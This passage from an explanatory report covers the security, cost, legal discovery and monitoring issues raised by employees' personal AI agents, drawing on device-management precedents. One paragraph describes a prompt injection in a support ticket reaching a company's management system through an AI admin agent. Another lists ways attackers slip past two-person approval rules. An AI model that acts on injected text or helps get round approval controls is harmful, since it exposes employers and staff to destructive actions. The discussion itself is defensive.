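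No attack of this size through an agent console seems to have become public. The Norwegian case is probably the better guide to what one would look like, since the attackers kept their access for about three months and used the management system to reach the mail.

CISA's recommendations after the Stryker attack apply to agents with little change. CISA recommends giving administrators only the powers their jobs need, and only over the users they manage. If an administrator in the Leeds office can change only that office's 200 agents, an attacker with her account can't touch the company's other 4,800. CISA also recommends that administrators log in with a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, which won't work on a fake login page.

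CISA also recommends requiring a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping. Microsoft had offered this in Intune since 2025, but the details show how easily such a rule can leave a gap:

- **Scripts.** Until June 2026, the approval rule covered only actions by a signed-in person, according to Recast Software's *Intune Multi Admin Approval now enforced on Graph API calls*. A script with a token of its own could avoid it. Intune's console handles up to 100 devices at a time, so wiping 80,000 in three hours would have taken a new batch about every 14 seconds. If that figure is right, the attackers almost certainly used a script, and the rule might not have stopped them.
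- **Other commands with the same effect.** In March an administrator complained on a Microsoft forum that the rule didn't cover a bulk "Autopilot reset", which can do as much damage as a wipe. In an agent console, disconnecting every app or replacing every agent's instructions could be just as destructive as deletion.
- **Two accounts held by one person.** An intruder who can create administrators might approve his own request from a second account. Creating an administrator or changing the approval rule therefore needs a second person as well. Intune already protects changes to the rule.

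A second approval also takes time, which matters if someone has just left a phone in a taxi. For agents, an employer could let any administrator pause them immediately but require two people to change their instructions, connect a new app to many of them or delete their memories. An attacker could still halt the company's agents, which would be expensive, but the employer could restart them with everything intact. The employer would also need copies of the agents' settings and logs outside the console, since the attackers in Norway deleted some of the logs there.

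Some administrators will soon be AI agents. Microsoft plans to give an AI agent that configures Intune policies its own agent identity. If such an agent reads text from outsiders, perhaps in a support ticket, a prompt injection could reach the management system through it. For that reason, the agent should never count as the second administrator.

An employer can apply these protections only to consoles it runs. The vendor runs the systems that administer Muse or a private Grok Bot, and an intruder in those systems could reach the agents of employees at many companies at once. The employer can still cancel its own tokens, as companies had to do after the break-in at Context.ai, if it hears about the intrusion and knows which employees had connected the agent.

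## Monitoring, costs and records: the employee's side

An employer can disconnect a personal agent much sooner if the employee has disclosed it. Employers needed similar cooperation to enrol personal phones in device management, and many employees refused. Employees have more reason to refuse now, because an agent's records can contain far more about its owner than a management server collected from a phone.

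### Why employees refused to enrol their phones

Employees mostly feared that their employer would watch them or erase their data. *BYOD Businesses Should Improve Personal Device Protection* (Eddy, 2014) reports a survey in which almost 70 percent of employees would have stopped using their own device for work if they knew their employer could remotely wipe or lock it. eWeek's *BYOD Security Issues Cause Headaches for Employees, IT Pros* describes another survey, in which 78 percent said they were unlikely to join a BYOD programme that let the employer see their personal apps or location.

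The fear of erasure was reasonable, as Saman Rajaee found when his former employer wiped his iPhone. The fear of surveillance was partly mistaken. In July 2013 the device management company MobileIron surveyed 2,997 workers in the United States, Britain and Germany. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, published the results with MobileIron's list of what an employer could see:

| Information on the phone | Could the employer see it? | What employees believed |
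|---|---|---|
| Work email and attachments | Yes, if they passed through the company's mail server | 28% thought it couldn't |
| Work contacts | Yes, on the same condition | Only about 22% thought it could |
| Location and a full list of apps | Yes | 41% were sure it could see nothing at all on the phone |
| Personal email, texts, photos and browsing | No | MobileIron said employees overestimated this, but SHRM gives no figure |

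These mistakes could lead employees to make bad decisions about enrolling their phones. One might refuse, to protect photographs that her employer couldn't see. Another might enrol without realising that her employer could see her list of apps, including one for managing diabetes. Android's work profile and Apple's User Enrollment now hide personal apps from the employer.

The surveys probably exaggerate how many people would act on their fears. BenefitsPRO's *Employees expect mobile device privacy at work* (2015) reports a 2015 poll for MobileIron in which 30 percent said they would quit if their employer could see the personal data on their phone. It is hard to believe that so many would have resigned, and MobileIron had products to sell to worried employers. But Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2023), had no such interest and also found widespread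 concern. It found that 70 percent of the public would consider any monitoring by an employer intrusive, and 83 percent would consider monitoring of personal devices intrusive, the highest share for any type of monitoring.

An employer that wants employees to register their agents should therefore explain what it will and won't look at. It could ask only for the vendor's name and the work accounts the agent uses, because it can disconnect the agent later with that information and doesn't need to see any conversations.

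### Who pays for an agent that work requires

Employees also objected to paying for work calls. Colin Cochran, a customer service manager at Schwan's Home Service in California, sued on behalf of about 1,500 managers who had used their own phones for work. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse necessary work expenses. Schwan's argued that the managers couldn't sue as a group because a court would have to examine each person's phone plan. Some managers had unlimited calls, and others had a plan somebody else paid for. The trial judge refused to let the group case go ahead.

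In *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service, Inc*, a California appeals court considered whether an employer must always contribute to an employee's phone bill or only when work adds to it. The court held that employees who must use their own phones for work calls are owed "a reasonable percentage of their cell phone bills", even if their minutes are unlimited (Ashmann-Gerst, 2014). Otherwise the employer could pass some of its running costs on to its staff, which section 2802 is meant to prevent. The court sent the question of whether employees could sue as a group back to the trial judge, so it did not decide what Schwan's owed. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in November 2014 (Kimberlin, 2014).

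The court gave no formula for a reasonable percentage. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, notes that the court mentioned Schwan's earlier practice of paying $2 a day but neither approved nor rejected it.

The same reasoning probably covers an agent subscription that work requires. Section 2802 isn't limited to phones, and a monthly subscription that an employee uses for both work and private tasks is much like a phone plan. If an employee pays $30 a month and 40 percent of her agent's tasks are for work, a reasonable share might be $12. She could claim the $12 even if she had bought the subscription for private use before her manager told her to use it at work.

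The harder issue is whether the employee "must" use the agent. An employer that only allows personal agents probably owes nothing. But if it supplies no agent and sets a workload that nobody can finish without one, she could argue that the expense was necessary even though nobody ordered her to pay it. If she uses a free agent, she has no bill for the employer to share.

Ogletree Deakins suggested that employers avoid the problem by issuing company phones and banning personal ones for work. Supplying a company agent would have the same effect. An employer that instead tells staff to use their own agents may owe them money, and would find it hard to argue later that those agents had no permission to access its mailboxes.

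### When data on an employee's phone is under the employer's control

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". A company doesn't possess the text messages on an employee's own phone, so the dispute is usually about control. Rodriguez, in *Who Has "Possession, Custody, or Control" of the Employee's Personal Mobile Device?*, explains the two main tests. Under the "legal right" test, a company controls data that a contract, law or policy entitles it to demand. Under the "practical ability" test, it controls any data it could get in practice, even without a right to it.

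Pork buyers who accused the food company Hormel and other producers of fixing prices wanted texts from employees' own phones. In *In re Pork Antitrust Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Bowbeer (2022) found that Hormel didn't have to produce them because it lacked control of them under either test. Hormel required MobileIron's app on any personal phone that used its data, but the app could not read or copy texts, and Hormel's policy claimed ownership only of data from its own systems. The policy let Hormel wipe the whole phone, but that did not give it control of the texts. Hormel also paid the monthly phone charges of employees with a business need, so contributing to an agent subscription probably wouldn't give an employer control of the agent's contents either.

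The e-signature company DocuSign lost the same argument in *Weston v. DocuSign, Inc* (2024), an investor lawsuit in the Northern District of California. According to the law firm Fredrikson, DocuSign's employment agreements required employees who sent company information from a personal device to search for it promptly if asked, and to let DocuSign access the device to retrieve it. The court held that this gave DocuSign a legal right to the texts on employees' phones, even though it didn't have the phones.

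The two decisions are consistent because the companies had written different rules, so an employer can partly choose its position through the rules it writes. A clause like DocuSign's would help an employer investigate a leak through a personal agent, but the employer might then have to search the same records for an opponent in court. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to keep business messages, so a bank has more reason to accept that burden than an engineering firm does.

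Rodriguez, himself a federal judge, dislikes both tests. The first lets a company keep awkward messages out of court by never claiming a right to them, and the second doesn't work well if an employee refuses. He proposes that courts normally treat the phones of directors, officers and managers as under the company's control, and that opponents subpoena other employees individually. LexBlog's *Court Declines to Compel Employer to Produce Data* (2023) points out that opponents can already subpoena employees individually when the company lacks control.

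### An agent's history on the vendor's servers

Suppose a competitor accuses the engineering firm of fixing prices, and one of the firm's employees used a private Dot to prepare her bids. The Dot's history is on OpenAI's servers, under her personal account. The competitor could try to get it from OpenAI, the employee or the firm.

OpenAI is probably the least promising source. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, one of the laws Rajaee relied on, likely prevents AI companies from disclosing chat contents in response to a civil subpoena. But the Act dates from 1986, and the article found no reported decision on whether a chatbot conversation counts as a protected communication. A log of the files an agent opened may be even harder to classify.

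A vendor that is being sued has less protection. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge upheld an order for the company to produce 20 million consumer chat logs. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?*, he considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls are wiretapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

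Chat histories are much easier to get from the employee. Colorado Lawyer concludes that anyone who can log in and retrieve or export a chat history has control of it. The employee might still object that the request is too broad or that some chats are legally privileged.

If the firm's policy is like Hormel's, it can cancel the Dot's access to the work mailbox but has no right to the history, much as Hormel could wipe a phone but not read its texts. If its contracts are like DocuSign's, a court might find that the firm controls the history. But the wording the court quoted concerned personal devices, and the Dot's history is in an online account. An employer that wants a right to the history should name AI accounts in the contract, and one that doesn't should avoid including such a clause by accident.

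In the nearest precedent, the New York Times sought work-related direct messages from OpenAI employees' personal X accounts. OpenAI replied that California law bars employers from requesting access to employees' social media accounts. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this argument, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*. She read the law as preventing employers from demanding passwords as a condition of employment, and found nothing in it to stop OpenAI from collecting work messages for a lawsuit. Applied to agents, this reading would let an employer ask for the conversations about the bids but not for the employee's login.

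If the firm had supplied the Dot as a company agent, the firm would hold the contract with OpenAI and could normally retrieve the history itself. It would then have control under either test and would have to stop routine deletion once it expected a lawsuit.

### Monitoring rules in Europe and Britain

European and British rules let employers monitor staff, but an employee's agreement is rarely enough to justify it. The Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection, explained in 2017 that employees are seldom free to refuse. The guidance in the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* takes the same view. An employer that wants to look for personal agents would normally have to do the following:

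1. **Define the purpose.** "Protecting customer data from unapproved agents" might be acceptable, but the ICO rules out monitoring "just in case".
2. **Find a legal basis.** The usual choice is the employer's legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the employee's. If the checks are likely to pick up health data or trade union membership, even by accident, the employer needs a further legal condition.
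3. **Choose the least intrusive method.** The Working Party prefers prevention to detection, so an employer that can block agents from the mailbox should do that before it reads anyone's traffic.
4. **Assess the risks.** A written impact assessment is compulsory for high-risk monitoring, and the ICO recommends one in every case.
5. **Tell employees.** They need to know what the employer collects and why. They can usually ask for a copy of their own data, and they can object if the employer relies on legitimate interests.

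The Working Party was stricter about employees' own devices. It said employers may not, in principle, open parts of a device that are presumably private, such as a photo folder. Monitoring a device's location or traffic may be unlawful if it also captures the employee's family life, so the employer needs a way to distinguish private from business use.

A ban on personal agents doesn't automatically justify looking for them. The ICO gives the example of an employer that forbids personal calls but tolerates a few in practice, and says the employer can't use the policy to justify monitoring. The same would apply to an employer that bans agents while its managers openly use them.

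### What an agent's log reveals

An employer that inspects a work app sees mostly work, but the log of an employee's own agent might show that in one morning it moved the Leeds call because of her chemotherapy, replied to her son's school, compared two divorce lawyers and summarised a customer's complaint. Anyone who reads the log to find the complaint also learns the rest. The log also contains messages from her relatives and friends, who have no connection with her employer.

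A single entry can be both work-related and private, so separating work entries from private ones isn't enough. The Working Party says employees should be able to mark calendar appointments as private, and employers should not then read them. But if an agent moves a call because of a private appointment and explains why, it can copy that appointment into a work record.

Keyword searches have the same weakness. In the pork case, the buyers proposed searching employees' phones for texts to or from 781 phone numbers, and for any other texts containing one of 330 keywords. The employees objected that this was far too broad. A search of the agent's log for "Leeds" would find the entry about chemotherapy.

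A better arrangement is for the employee to search her own log and hand over only what concerns the customer. DocuSign's agreements included a duty of this kind. The employee could leave out something embarrassing, so in a serious dispute an independent lawyer might have to check her selection. But the employer can often answer ordinary questions, such as which files the agent copied, more reliably from its own file service.

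### Covert monitoring, notices and company records

An employer can look for agents secretly, tell employees what it finds on their laptops, or check only its own accounts. The more intrusive methods don't necessarily find more:

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Covert monitoring of a work laptop | Programs, websites and perhaps screen contents, before the employee has a reason to hide anything | A hosted agent she uses from a private phone, and whatever its vendor stores |
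| Notice with acknowledgement | Agents that a scan finds on the laptop, and whether she has seen the policy | The same, plus agents that ran between scans or that she moved elsewhere after a notice |
| Checks of company accounts | Connected apps, their permissions, logins and the files they opened | What an agent did with the data afterwards, and often whether a login was hers or the agent's |

The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct where a warning would undermine the investigation. Senior management must authorise the monitoring, and the employer has to limit it to a specific target and the shortest possible time. In most cases the monitoring should not capture personal emails. A general search for unapproved agents is unlikely to qualify, but an investigation of one employee suspected of selling customer data might.

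Notices are easier to justify. Canale and Soulis, whose detector informs users but blocks nothing, argue that silent discovery gives an employer a list but doesn't help employees comply. They also point out that clicking "acknowledge" shows only that an employee received the information, and doesn't amount to consent. French law requires employers to tell staff about a monitoring tool before it collects data on them. Companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, the staff's elected representatives. A detector that scans every hour can build up a timeline of when someone works with an agent, even if it never reads a prompt. The employer therefore has to decide how long to keep the results and who may see them.

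Checks of company accounts reveal the least about employees' private lives, and they can find hosted agents that the other two methods miss. They still count as monitoring under the European rules. A work mailbox may contain messages to a union representative or the company doctor, so an employer should start with the list of connected apps and the access logs, without opening the messages. If an unfamiliar app has been opening customer files at night, the employer can cancel its access immediately and ask the employee about it afterwards.
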